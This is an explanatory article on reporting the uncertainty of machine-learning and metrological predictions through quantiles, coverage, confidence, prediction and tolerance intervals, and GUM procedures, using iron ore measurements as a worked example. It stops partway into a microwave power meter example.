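# Reporting the uncertainty of machine-learning predictions with quantiles and intervals instead of a mean and variance

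## What a mean and a variance leave out

Many machine-learning models predict a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, a blood pressure, or the load at which a metal part breaks. The simplest prediction is a single number for each new case. Uncertainty quantification is the study of how far the true value may lie from that number, and the most common way to report this uncertainty is to give a variance with the prediction. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, describes the usual design as a neural network with two outputs, one for the mean of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and one for its variance.

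Users often need a range that holds the true value with 95% probability, or the chance that the quantity exceeds a safety limit. Getting either from a mean and a variance requires assuming a shape for the distribution. Quantiles and intervals give this information directly, and a model can supply them in place of the variance or alongside it.

*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with the example of a clinician who will prescribe a drug if some physiological quantity exceeds a limit. Suppose the prediction is above the limit. If the clinician has only the prediction, and the true value is equally likely to be above or below that prediction, the clinician knows only that the probability of exceeding the limit is more than one half. If the prediction comes with a 95% interval that lies wholly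 above the limit, the probability is more than 0.95. A full distribution also gives the probability that the quantity is below the limit and the drug is unnecessary. All of this depends on correct labels. If an interval labelled 95% has a real probability of 80%, it misses the true value four times as often as the clinician expects.

### The predictive distribution and its summaries

Write Y for the unknown value and x for the model's inputs. The predictive distribution is the probability distribution that the model assigns to Y for those inputs. Its density f gives probabilities as areas: the chance that Y lies between a and b is the area under f from a to b. The distribution function F accumulates that area from the left:

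$$F(y) = P(Y \le y) = \int_{-\infty}^{y} f(t)\,dt$$

The mean and the variance are two averages over the density:

$$\mu = \int y\, f(y)\,dy, \qquad \sigma^2 = \int (y-\mu)^2 f(y)\,dy$$

The square root of the variance, σ, is the standard deviation. In metrology, the science of measurement, an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation is called a standard uncertainty, and the quantity to be measured is called the measurand. Harris and colleagues follow metrological practice and treat the measurand as a random variable, whose distribution is the most complete description of what is known about it. A standard uncertainty and an interval are both legitimate summaries of that distribution, but they are not interchangeable, and problems arise in converting a standard uncertainty to an interval.

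A quantile is the value below which the quantity falls with a stated probability. Valdenegro-Toro defines the quantile function as the inverse of the distribution function:

$$q(\tau) = F^{-1}(\tau) = \inf\{y : F(y) \ge \tau\}$$

The second form, the smallest y at which F reaches τ, covers distributions whose F has jumps or flat stretches. The median is q(0.5). Two quantiles make a central interval, which leaves the same probability outside on each side. For a total probability p it runs from

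$$q\!\left(\tfrac{1-p}{2}\right) \quad \text{to} \quad q\!\left(\tfrac{1+p}{2}\right)$$

so a central 95% interval lies between the 2.5% and the 97.5% quantiles. Other constructions exist, such as the shortest interval with the same probability, and which kind a report uses can matter, as the measurements of a certified iron ore will show.

For a Gaussian distribution the mean and the standard deviation fix every quantile, because

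$$q(\tau) = \mu + \sigma z_\tau$$

where z is the corresponding quantile of the Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For τ = 0.975 it is 1.96. Hence the familiar rule that the mean plus or minus about two standard deviations makes a 95% interval. The 1.96 is a property of the Gaussian shape and comes from nowhere in the model's two outputs.

None of this applies to models that sort things into categories; the subject here is continuous outputs. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, point out that the output of a classification model, such as a type of land cover, is a nominal property, meaning that its values have no natural order and no distances between them. A program may code forest as 1 and water as 2, but averaging those codes is meaningless, so a category has no mean or variance.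 Instead, the estimate is the most probable class, and the probabilities of all the classes express the uncertainty.

### Two kinds of spread, and a test for intervals

A predictive distribution can be wide for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is scatter in the quantity that the model's inputs cannot explain, such as sensor noise. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, which more or better data can reduce. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, show how both enter one distribution. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D for its training data. Then

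$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

The first factor is the scatter that would remain if the parameters were certain. The second weights each setting of the parameters by its plausibility after training. The variance splits in the same way:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_\theta\big(\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \theta)\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathrm{E}(Y \mid \theta)\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

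where all terms are for the given x and D. The split is useful for deciding whether to collect more data, but it depends partly on the kind of model. Haußmann and colleagues give the roll of a die as an example: it is pure chance for a coarse model and, in principle, predictable for one that includes the die's motion in enough detail.

Whatever the source of the spread, there is a direct way to check intervals. Coverage is the fraction of true values that fall inside the stated intervals, and the figure to compare it with is the probability claimed. For intervals C(x) with a claimed probability p, correct coverage means

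$$P\big(Y \in C(x)\big) = p$$

Haußmann and colleagues take this probability over the training data, the random elements of training, and the new case, so it is an average. If a model's 95% intervals contain the truth in every easy case and in 90% of the hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, the model has the intended 95% coverage overall, but a user with only hard cases gets 90%. Observed coverage also has sampling error. If the true coverage is 95%, the standard deviation of the observed coverage is 2.2 percentage points with 100 independent test cases and 0.7 with 1,000.

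Coverage at one level is a narrower property than calibration. Uncertainties are calibrated if they match the observed errors. For a whole distribution, this must hold at every probability, so events with a stated chance of 1%, for example, should happen 1% of the time. Haußmann and colleagues note that a model can have correct coverage at one level and fail at others. A model can also achieve coverage with very wide intervals, so any comparison should include sharpness, the narrowness of the stated distributions or intervals.

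### One mean, one variance, two distributions

Take a model that reports a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, in whatever unit. A Gaussian distribution fits this report. So does an exponential distribution, a standard description of waiting times, which has the density

$$f(y) = e^{-y} \quad \text{for } y \ge 0$$

and no probability at all below zero. Its mean and its variance are both exactly 1. Its distribution function is 1 − e^(−y), so its quantiles are easy to write down: q(τ) = −ln(1 − τ).

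| | Gaussian | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Coverage of 1 ± 1 | 68.3% | 86.5% |
| Coverage of 1 ± 1.96 | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| Coverage of 1 ± 2.58 | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Central 95% interval | −0.96 to 2.96 | 0.03 to 3.69 |
| 99% quantile | 3.33 | 4.61 |
| Probability of a value below 0 | 0.159 | 0 |
| Probability of a value above 5 | 0.00003 | 0.0067 |

Suppose the true distribution is exponential with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the user applies the Gaussian rule for a 95% interval. The interval 1 ± 1.96 runs from −0.96 to 2.96 and covers 94.8% of the true values, so checking coverage only at the 95% level would not reveal a problem.

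About a quarter of the 95% interval, which runs from −0.96 to 2.96, lies below zero, although the quantity cannot be negative. The Gaussian rule implies that 2.5% of values fall below the interval and 2.5% above it, but in fact none fall below and 5.2% fall above. For someone who worries only about high values, the error rate is about twice what the label implies. The total coverage is close to 95% only because of the level chosen. An interval of one standard deviation either side of the mean covers far more than the Gaussian rule implies, an interval of 2.58 covers less, and the actual coverage happens to match the implied coverage near 95%.

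The two distributions disagree much more further into the tail. A value above 5 occurs about once in 150 cases under the exponential and about once in 32,000 under the Gaussian, a difference of more than two hundredfold, even though both have the same mean and variance. If 5 is the load at which something breaks, the probability of exceeding it is the number in the table that matters.

Metrologists have long had to deal with the impossible negative values. *Software Support for Metrology Best Practice Guide No. 6*, from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, discusses chemical concentrations so low that the uncertainty is as large as the value. An instrument may well return a negative reading there, and the guide accepts such readings as valid observations, although the concentration itself cannot be negative. It keeps the symmetric distribution for the reading, X, and models the real concentration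 as the larger of X and zero. In the example, this corrects the lower end by gathering the Gaussian's 16% of negative probability into a spike at exactly zero. The distribution above zero doesn't change, so the 97.5% quantile stays at 2.96 and the chance of exceeding 5 stays at 0.00003.

There is still a principled argument for the Gaussian. Haußmann and colleagues note, in discussing how to choose a distribution before seeing data, that if only the mean and variance are known, the Gaussian is the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning the one that adds the least information beyond those two numbers. But if the quantity is also known to be nonnegative, the maximum-entropy distribution with mean 1 and variance 1 is the exponential. The same principle can therefore justify either column of the table, depending on whether that constraint is included.

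Information can also be lost inside the model. A popular way to include epistemic uncertainty is to use an ensemble. Several networks, trained from different random starting points, each give a Gaussian, and the prediction is the equal-weight mixture of these Gaussians. Harris and colleagues give the correct formulas for the mixture's mean and variance but also describe the mixture as Gaussian, which is true only if all the members give the same distribution. Suppose two members both have a mean of 1 but have variances of 0.25 and 1.75. The mixture has mean 1 and variance 1, and all of that variance is aleatoric by the formula above because the means are equal. The mixture's chance of exceeding 5 is 0.0006, about twenty times the chance under a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance. If the means differ enough, the mixture can have two peaks, a possibility that comes up again in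 the blood pressure example.

### What holds for every shape

Some statements need only the mean and the variance. The best known is Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability of a value k or more standard deviations from the mean, in either direction:

$$P(|Y-\mu| \ge k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{k^2}$$

To bring the right-hand side down to 5%, k must be the square root of 20, or 4.47. The price falls if the distribution has a single peak. Vysochanskij and Petunin proved that in that case, for k above about 1.63,

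$$P(|Y-\mu| \ge k\sigma) \le \frac{4}{9k^2}$$

and k = 2.98 is enough. For a limit on one side only, the right tool is Cantelli's inequality:

$$P(Y-\mu \ge k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

This gives k = 4.36 for 5%. Applied to the model that reported a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the bounds look like this:

| Assumption | Statement at 95% | k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | interval | 1.96 | −0.96 to 2.96 |
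| One peak (Vysochanskij and Petunin) | interval | 2.98 | −1.98 to 3.98 |
| Any shape (Chebyshev) | interval | 4.47 | −3.47 to 5.47 |
| Gaussian | upper limit | 1.64 | 2.64 |
| Any shape (Cantelli) | upper limit | 4.36 | 5.36 |

Chebyshev's interval, which assumes nothing about the distribution's shape, extends 4.47 standard deviations either side of the mean instead of the Gaussian 1.96, so it is more than twice as wide. Assuming only that the distribution has a single peak removes most of the extra width. In the exponential case, both intervals are safe but wider than necessary, with the single-peak interval covering 98.1% of outcomes and Chebyshev's covering 99.6%.

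For a distribution of arbitrary shape, no inequality based only on the mean and standard deviation can give a tighter limit than Cantelli's. A quantity that equals 5 with probability 1/17 and 0.75 otherwise has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. It is never negative, and it reaches 5 with probability 0.059, exactly Cantelli's limit for k = 4. A quantity that equals 0 or 2 with equal probability has the same mean and standard deviation but never reaches 5. So if a report gives only a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability of 5 or more could be anything from zero to 5.9%.

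The bounds also assume that the mean and variance are correct, but a trained model only estimates them. If the estimated standard deviation is half the true one, an interval that extends 4.47 estimated standard deviations on either side of the mean covers only 2.24 true ones, and Chebyshev's inequality then guarantees only 80% coverage. The variance must also be finite, which it may not be when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are frequent, as in some molecular-energy models.

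### Where quantiles come from

Four routes lead to a quantile, and each puts an assumption in a different place.

- **An assumed shape.** The model estimates the parameters of a chosen distribution, and a formula such as μ + 1.96σ turns them into quantiles, which are as good as the choice.
- **Sampling.** A computer draws many values from the predictive distribution, for example by repeating the prediction with different plausible parameters and adding the scatter each time, and the value that 97.5% of the draws do not exceed estimates the 97.5% quantile.
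- **Direct training.** The model has one output for each quantile wanted and learns it by minimising the pinball loss, which penalises errors above and below at different rates so that the best constant answer is the quantile and no distribution need be named.
- **Errors on held-out data.** The developer keeps a calibration set out of training, measures the model's errors on it and uses a quantile of their sizes as the half-width of future intervals, which gives the claimed average coverage under exchangeability, the assumption that past and new cases could be reordered without changing their joint distribution.

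### When the two numbers are enough

A mean and a variance are enough when, for example, the distribution is known to be close to Gaussian. According to NPL's guide, it is reasonable to assume a Gaussian when errors come from many sources and no single one dominates. This is because of the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent contributions approaches a Gaussian under mild conditions, whatever the distribution of each. The parameters of a curve fitted to many data points often have a nearly Gaussian distribution.

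Whether a Gaussian is a close enough approximation depends on the question. The average of 30 independent readings from the exponential distribution above has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.18, and its distribution already looks like a bell. A Gaussian puts 2.5% of the probability more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. The true figure is 3.4%, a difference many users could accept. Beyond four standard deviations above the mean, the Gaussian gives 0.003%, while the true probability is 0.04%, about twelve times as much. As more readings are averaged, the middle of the distribution becomes close to Gaussian well before the tails do, so evidence that supports a 95% interval may be of very little use for judging the probability of a one-in-ten-thousand event.

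The other case is a decision that depends only on squared error. If the cost of acting on a value a is the square of its distance from the truth, the expected cost is

$$\mathrm{E}\big((Y-a)^2\big) = \sigma^2 + (\mu - a)^2$$

Under squared-error loss, the best choice is a = μ and the expected loss is σ², whatever the shape of the distribution. Shape also doesn't matter when we combine several independent unbiased estimates to minimize variance, since each estimate's weight is proportional to the inverse of its variance.

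Predicting too low and predicting too high seldom cost the same. Suppose Y is the demand for a spare part, and each unit short costs nineteen times as much as each unit left over. The stock that minimises the expected cost is the 95% quantile of Y, since 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95. If demand has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, this quantile is 2.64 units for a Gaussian distribution and 3.00 for an exponential one. A manager who stocks 2.64 units when demand is exponential runs short 7.1% of the time instead of 5%.

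## Sixteen measurements of iron ore and the intervals they support

Even when a Gaussian distribution fits the data, the label "95% interval" leaves open what the interval is supposed to contain. A certified iron ore shows how much this matters. The ore is Standard Reference Material 690, a powder that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has supplied in 100-gram units since 1978. Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo (2021), in *Coverage Intervals*, took 16 recent determinations of its iron content by X-ray fluorescence, two from each of eight bottles. In percent by mass, and in ascending order, the results were:

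66.46, 66.51, 66.57, 66.77, 66.84, 66.97, 67.01, 67.05, 67.07, 67.09, 67.16, 67.23, 67.43, 67.54, 67.65, 68.30

The average is 67.10 and the standard deviation, s, is 0.47. Stoudt and colleagues used these numbers to compute three intervals: 66.85 to 67.35 for the average iron content of all the units, 66.07 to 68.14 for a single unit shipped to a customer, and 65.95 to 68.25, which is meant to contain 90% of the units. All three are labeled 95%, but the widest is more than four times as wide as the narrowest.

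### The average of all units

A confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value of a parameter with a stated frequency when someone repeats the whole experiment many times. The parameter here is ω, the mean of the distribution that produced the determinations. If that distribution is Gaussian and the m determinations are independent, the ratio

$$\frac{\bar w - \omega}{s/\sqrt{m}}$$

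follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, whatever the true mean and standard deviation are. Student's t looks like a Gaussian with heavier tails, which allow for the error in s. With 15 degrees of freedom, 95% of it lies within 2.131 of zero, so the interval is

$$\bar w \pm 2.131\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{16}} = 67.10 \pm 0.25$$

The Anderson–Darling test, a standard check for Gaussian shape, gave a p-value of 0.41. This is no evidence against the Gaussian assumption, but with only 16 values the test could detect only a large departure from it. Stoudt and colleagues remark that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value is Gaussian, fits even better. The choice hardly matters here because the scatter is only 0.7% of the value, and a lognormal that narrow is almost symmetric.

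The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that this particular interval, from these 16 values, contains ω. A credible interval is one to which a Bayesian posterior distribution assigns a stated probability, and computing it requires a prior distribution for every unknown. For ω, Stoudt and colleagues chose a beta distribution, which is defined between 0 and 1, with its mean at 66.858%, the average that five laboratories had found some 40 years earlier. They made it as wide as a beta distribution with that mean and a plausible shape can be. Its standard deviation is 23 percentage points, about two hundred times the uncertainty that the new data leave. For the standard deviation of the determinations, they chose a half-Cauchy prior, which has a very long upper tail, and set its median from the scatter of the same 16 values, a shortcut known as empirical Bayes. The resulting credible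 interval is 66.86 to 67.35. With priors this vague, the Bayesian and classical calculations agree to within 0.01, though their results are interpreted differently.

Other methods do not assume a Gaussian distribution. Inverting Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the deviations from a candidate centre, assumes only that the distribution is symmetric and gives 66.83 to 67.33. A robust estimator that tolerates large errors in up to half of the data gives 66.82 to 67.30. Both centre on 67.06 instead of 67.10 because the highest value, 68.30, affects them less.

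### One unit, or nine units in ten

Customers, as Stoudt and colleagues point out, care about the unit they receive. A prediction interval is meant to contain one future value with a stated probability. The difference between a new value and the average of the old ones has two sources of variance, the scatter of the new value and the error of the average, so the half-width becomes

$$2.131\, s\,\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{16}} = 1.03$$

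Bayesian statisticians call their version a predictive interval. It comes from the previous section's integral, which averages the scatter over the plausible parameters. Stoudt and colleagues estimated it by sampling, and the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of their draws are 66.08 and 68.13.

These intervals predict a measured value. Stoudt and colleagues define the future observation as the iron content that a comparable method would find in one unit. When they fitted a model with separate terms for variation between and within bottles, they estimated a standard deviation of zero between bottles and 0.5 within them. Almost all the scatter therefore comes from repeated measurement of the same bottle, and the true iron content of a customer's bottle may be much closer to 67.10 than the prediction interval suggests. Similarly, if a machine-learning model's training labels contain measurement error,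 its prediction intervals describe the next label, which includes that error too.

A tolerance interval is meant to contain a stated share of a population, called its content, with a stated confidence. For a content of 90% and a confidence of 95%, the Gaussian calculation gives 65.95 to 68.25. If many laboratories repeated the experiment and the calculation, 95% of their intervals would contain at least 90% of the distribution. A 95% prediction interval contains 95% of the distribution only on average over experiments, and some experiments yield intervals that contain much less.

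| Target | Method | Assumed shape | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all units | Student's t | Gaussian | 66.85 to 67.35 |
| | Bayesian credible | Gaussian, with priors | 66.86 to 67.35 |
| | Signed-rank test | Symmetric | 66.83 to 67.33 |
| | Robust estimator | Tolerates outliers | 66.82 to 67.30 |
| One unit | Student's t | Gaussian | 66.07 to 68.14 |
| | Bayesian predictive | Gaussian, with priors | 66.08 to 68.13 |
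| | Robust estimator | Tolerates outliers | 66.12 to 68.00 |
| | Smallest to largest value | None (reaches only 88%) | 66.46 to 68.30 |
| 90% of units | Gaussian tolerance | Gaussian | 65.95 to 68.25 |
| | Bayesian tolerance | Gaussian, with priors | 65.84 to 68.37 |
| | Non-parametric tolerance | None | 66.38 to 69.40 |

Methods that assume a Gaussian give similar intervals for the same target, but intervals for different targets differ greatly. The table doesn't show how much the choice between central and shortest intervals can matter, because the distributions behind it are nearly symmetric and the two intervals almost coincide. They differ more for the exponential distribution with mean 1, where the central 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 3.69 and the shortest from 0 to 3.00.

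The non-parametric prediction interval makes no assumption about the distribution's shape and runs from the smallest measurement to the largest. Stoudt and colleagues asked their software for 95% coverage, but with only 16 measurements they got 88.24%, or 15/17. The 16 values divide the number line into 17 slots, with 15 between neighbouring values and one beyond each end. If the next value comes from the same continuous distribution, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 17 values, so it has a 1/17 chance of landing in each slot. The interval covers the 15 inner slots. No interval with its ends at two of the 16 values has higher coverage, and reaching 95%, or 38/40, takes 39 values.

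The non-parametric tolerance interval has the full 95% stated confidence, but its upper end, 69.40, is 1.1 points above the highest measurement, 68.30. With 16 values from a continuous distribution, the range from smallest to largest holds 90% of the distribution with a confidence of only 49%, so the method has to extrapolate beyond the data, and how far it does so depends largely on that single high value.

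### The GUM's route from a standard uncertainty to an interval

Most measurement laboratories follow the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), whose main text is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which represents eight international organisations, maintains the guide. The GUM deals mainly with quantities that a laboratory calculates from other quantities. For example, a Pitot tube gives airspeed from a pressure difference Δ and the density of air ρ through the formula v = √(2Δ/ρ). In general, the estimate is y = f(x₁, …, xₙ), and each input xᵢ has a standard uncertainty u(xᵢ). Stoudt and colleagues break the GUM's procedure into three steps.

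**Combine the variances.** Input i contributes an amount uᵢ(y), which is its own standard uncertainty multiplied by the size of the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ. For uncorrelated inputs the squares of these contributions add up,

$$u^2(y) = u_1^2(y) + \cdots + u_n^2(y)$$

with extra terms if the inputs are correlated. If the pressure difference and the density in the Pitot formula each have a relative standard uncertainty of 2%, the airspeed has one of 1.4%.

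**Assign a distribution.** The laboratory uses a Gaussian if all the input uncertainties rest on effectively unlimited data. Otherwise it uses Student's t with an effective number of degrees of freedom from the Welch–Satterthwaite formula,

$$\nu_{\text{eff}} = \frac{u^4(y)}{\sum_i u_i^4(y)/\nu_i}$$

where νᵢ is the number of degrees of freedom behind input i.

The next step is to choose the **coverage factor**, the number k for which y ± k u(y) contains the required probability under that distribution. The half-width U = k u(y) is the expanded uncertainty, and y ± U is a coverage interval.

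For the average iron content, u is 0.47/√16, or 0.117, the degrees of freedom are 15, and k is 2.131, so the interval is the same as the confidence interval, 66.85 to 67.35. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) notes that engineers mostly skip calculating k and use k = 2 for approximately 95%. That shortcut gives 94% coverage with 16 Gaussian readings and 86% with four, for which the correct factor is 3.18.

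The second step assumes a shape for the distribution, which the GUM justifies with a linear approximation and the central limit theorem. Near the true values of the inputs, f is roughly a constant plus a weighted sum of the input errors, so the theorem is relevant if there are many inputs. Stoudt and colleagues object that many measurement formulas have very few inputs. The Pitot tube formula has two, and for such cases they call the appeal to the theorem "mere wishful thinking". The Berry–Esseen bound limits how far a sum of a few terms can be from a Gaussian, but it requires the third moments of the inputs, and the GUM's method uses only means and variances. The t distribution also requires the estimated variance to behave like a multiple of a chi-squared variable and to be independent of y, and laboratories can't easily check any of these assumptions.

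The harm this does depends on the inputs. If two inputs contribute equally and each has a rectangular distribution, in which all values between two limits are equally likely, their sum has a triangular distribution, and the Gaussian factor of 1.96 covers 96.0% of it. If one rectangular input dominates, the correct factor is 1.65, and 1.96 covers the whole distribution. The theorem doesn't apply in either case, but the interval is too wide rather than too narrow. Skewed or heavy-tailed inputs can make it too narrow.

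Possolo and Bodnar (2022) constructed a symmetric distribution with four possible values, −100, −1, 1 and 100, to show that U can be much smaller than u. If −100 and 100 have a total probability of 4%, for example, the standard deviation is 20, but the interval from −1 to 1 covers 96%. The expanded uncertainty U is then 1, a twentieth of the standard uncertainty u.

### What a coverage interval means

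The GUM avoids calling its intervals confidence intervals. It describes a coverage interval as one expected to encompass a large fraction of the values "that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand". Stoudt and colleagues find that this description doesn't match the way the GUM constructs the interval, which is the way one constructs a classical confidence interval. The GUM's interpretation, in which the probability expresses incomplete knowledge of a fixed quantity, is closest to that of a credible interval, but the GUM contains no Bayesian procedure and no example of a credible interval. The phrase about a large fraction of values also suggests a tolerance interval, which would need a second percentage.

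*Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis* disputes the Bayesian reading. It argues that the GUM is for the most part "fundamentally frequentist", citing its treatment of repeated readings, the Welch–Satterthwaite formula and the expanded uncertainties. The dispute does not change the numerical results for the iron ore, but it matters when a laboratory has few readings or real prior knowledge, or combines statistical results with expert judgement.

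The standard uncertainty itself is less stable than the interval. Cox and O'Hagan (2022), in *Meaningful expression of uncertainty in measurement*, compare the GUM with its Supplement 1 of 2008, which propagates whole distributions by Monte Carlo sampling. For the mean of n Gaussian readings, the Supplement treats the t distribution as a distribution for the measurand and reports its standard deviation, which is larger than the GUM's s/√n by the factor

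$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n-3}}$$

The Supplement's standard uncertainty is 1.07 times the GUM's for 16 readings and 1.41 times for five. For three or fewer readings, the standard deviation of the Supplement's distribution is infinite or undefined. For the iron ore, the GUM's standard uncertainty is 0.117 and the Supplement's is 0.126, but both documents give a 95% interval of 66.85 to 67.35.

Cox and O'Hagan conclude that a standard uncertainty has no concrete meaning to its recipient, because the chance that the quantity lies within one or two standard deviations of the estimate depends on the tails of the distribution. They recommend reporting the median and a "characteristic uncertainty", c, defined so that the estimate plus or minus 2c is a 95% coverage interval. For the mean of the ore, c would be 0.125. This summary is still a convenient two numbers, and the second now has a definite meaning,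 but a symmetric interval doesn't show any skew. Cox and O'Hagan regard the full distribution as the primary result.

### What a certificate has to state

EURAMET, the association of Europe's national metrology institutes, notes that the standard ISO 17034 does not permit laboratories to leave uncertainty out of a reference material's certificate. The GUM lists what a report with an expanded uncertainty should contain: a definition of the measurand, the result as y ± U with its unit, the factor k (or both k and u), and the approximate probability together with how the laboratory arrived at it. That probability depends on the distribution. In the GUM's example statement, for a 100-gram mass standard, k is 2.26 "based on the t-distribution" with nine degrees of freedom.

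A statement for the 16 determinations in this form would read: average iron mass fraction of all units, (67.10 ± 0.25)%, where the expanded uncertainty is the product of a standard uncertainty of 0.117% and a coverage factor of 2.13 from the t distribution with 15 degrees of freedom, for a coverage probability of 95%. (NIST's actual certificate also draws on other methods of measurement, so its numbers need not be these.)

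Someone who wants to use the value in a further calculation needs u, and can't recover it from 0.25 without k. Someone who wants a 99% interval needs to know the distribution, because the t distribution gives 67.10 ± 0.35 and a Gaussian would give ± 0.30. Without the words "average of all units", a customer could easily take ± 0.25 as the range for a measurement of one bottle.

### The 2014 draft and the GUM in 2026

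In December 2014 the JCGM circulated a draft that would have replaced the GUM, partly because of confusion over intervals. A JCGM (2012) report on a survey of users put the GUM's conflicting views of probability first among the reasons for revision and said they cause problems "especially in the evaluation of a coverage interval". Meija writes in *Guides in Metrology* that the draft took a consistently Bayesian approach, which accommodates non-Gaussian distributions more naturally and makes effective degrees of freedom unnecessary in many simple cases.

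The draft also changed how laboratories would calculate U from u. *Calculation of Expanded Uncertainty in Measurements Using the Kurtosis Method* (Zakharov and Botsyura, 2019) describes the draft's procedure as independent of the measurand's distribution and shows that the resulting expanded uncertainty can be wrong by more than 100%. One would expect an error this large from an interval that must hold for every shape of distribution. Chebyshev's factor of 4.47 is 128% larger than the Gaussian 1.96, and it would more than double the width of the interval for the average iron content. *A Distribution-Independent Bound on the Level of Confidence* (Estler, 1997) had already used Chebyshev's inequality to bound the coverage of a measurement result from u and k alone. Zakharov and Botsyura instead use the kurtosis of the input distributions, a measure of how heavy their tails are, and get results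 close to those of Monte Carlo.

By Meija's account, the great majority of comments strongly opposed the draft, and the critics included the national institutes of the United States, Germany, Canada and France. Many saw too little reason to replace a guide that worked for them and thought the cost of new procedures in calibration and testing laboratories was disproportionate. Some raised technical problems, including the treatment of uncertainties with very few degrees of freedom, where a Bayesian standard deviation can become infinite. Meija's summary does not list the width of the new intervals among the objections. The committee received more than 1,000 comments, including some duplicates, and JCGM's *Minutes of the meeting held on Monday 15 May 2017* (2017) record the view that the draft needed "a radical revamp, if not a complete rewrite". The committee moved instead to a suite of documents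 that would include the existing GUM.

The 2008 text is still in force at the end of 2026, with one small change. ISO's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2026) is an amendment on nonlinear formulas. The committee draft, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), shows what it adds: when f is strongly curved and the inputs are Gaussian and independent, the estimate y needs the correction

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\,u^2(x_i)$$

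For example, if the side of a square measures 10 with a standard uncertainty of 1, the estimate of its area becomes 101 instead of 100. The draft amendment does not change the three steps to a coverage interval. In January 2026, according to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee expected to publish a new part with 16 worked examples by July and had a part on Monte Carlo methods in draft. Its working group on the GUM had also held a workshop on artificial intelligence, which highlighted the need for a shared terminology between metrologists and AI researchers.

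### Average response and individual case

A regression model faces the same choice of target as the chemists did. For given inputs x it can state an interval for the average response, E(Y | x), or for the individual value Y. The iron ore is the simplest such model, one with no inputs at all. The variance of a new determination around the prediction is

$$s^2 + \frac{s^2}{16} = 0.221 + 0.014$$

where 0.221 is the aleatoric part and 0.014 the epistemic part. An interval for the average uses only the 0.014. Seven of the 16 determinations lie between 66.85 and 67.35, and under the Gaussian assumption a new one has a 39% chance of doing so.

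More data make the difference between the two intervals larger. With 1,600 determinations and the same scatter, the 95% interval for the average would shrink to ± 0.02, while the one for a new determination would still be ± 0.92. Developers can easily produce the narrower interval by accident, either by retraining a model on resampled versions of its data and taking quantiles of the predictions, or by reporting only how much the mean predictions of an ensemble disagree. Both methods describe uncertainty about the average response. That suits a buyer who pays for the average iron content of a shipload, but a doctor with one patient or an engineer with one part needs the scatter of individual cases added before the quantiles are taken.

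## A trained model as part of a measuring instrument

The GUM calculates an interval from each input's estimate and standard uncertainty, assuming a shape for the output's distribution. GUM Supplement 1 instead carries each input's whole distribution through the measurement formula, so the calculation also gives the shape of the output's distribution. The formula can be a trained neural network, because the method only needs to run it many times. But a network learns from a limited set of examples, and the interval should also account for the errors this causes.

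### From input distributions to output quantiles

JCGM sets out the calculation in six steps:

1. Choose the number of draws, M.
2. Draw M sets of input values at random from the distributions of the inputs.
3. Put each set through the formula, which gives M values of the output.
4. Sort these values from smallest to largest.
5. Take their mean as the estimate and their standard deviation as the standard uncertainty.
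6. Read the interval off the sorted list. With a million values, the central 95% interval runs from the 25,000th to the 975,000th.

The laboratory has to supply the input distributions, and the Supplement gives rules for common situations. If the laboratory knows only an upper and a lower limit, it uses a rectangular distribution. If it has only an estimate and its standard uncertainty, it uses a Gaussian, and if it has a series of Gaussian readings, it uses a Student's t. It uses a U-shaped distribution for a temperature that cycles under a thermostat, because the temperature spends most of its time near the two extremes. Inputs that depend on each other need a joint distribution.

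The number of draws needed depends on the shape of the output distribution and on the probability p claimed for the interval. JCGM advises at least 10,000/(1 − p) draws, which is 200,000 for a 95% interval and a million for a 99% one. A million draws can often be expected to give the length of a 95% interval correctly to one or two significant digits. An adaptive version adds draws in blocks of at least 10,000 until the estimate, the standard uncertainty and both ends of the interval have stabilized, with the ends usually taking the longest.

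If a single run of the formula takes hours, as it may in a large engineering simulation, the Supplement suggests making 50 or 100 draws, taking their mean and standard deviation, and assuming a Gaussian. This still accounts for curvature in the formula, but it brings back the assumption about the distribution's shape that the method was supposed to remove.

The interval can be the central one or the shortest one. For a skewed distribution with one peak, the shortest interval includes the most probable value, which the central interval may miss. But the shortest interval depends on the scale. When someone converts a result to its square root or to decibels, converting the ends of the central interval gives the central interval on the new scale, because those ends are quantiles. The shortest interval, converted the same way, is generally no longer the shortest.

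### The microwave power meter

An example in the Supplement shows how badly the usual method can fail on a simple formula. To calibrate a microwave power meter, an engineer connects it and a standard meter in turn to the same signal generator. The meter reflects a little of the power that reaches it. If the standard and the generator reflect nothing, the fraction of power lost in this way is

$$\delta Y = X_1^2 + X_2^2$$

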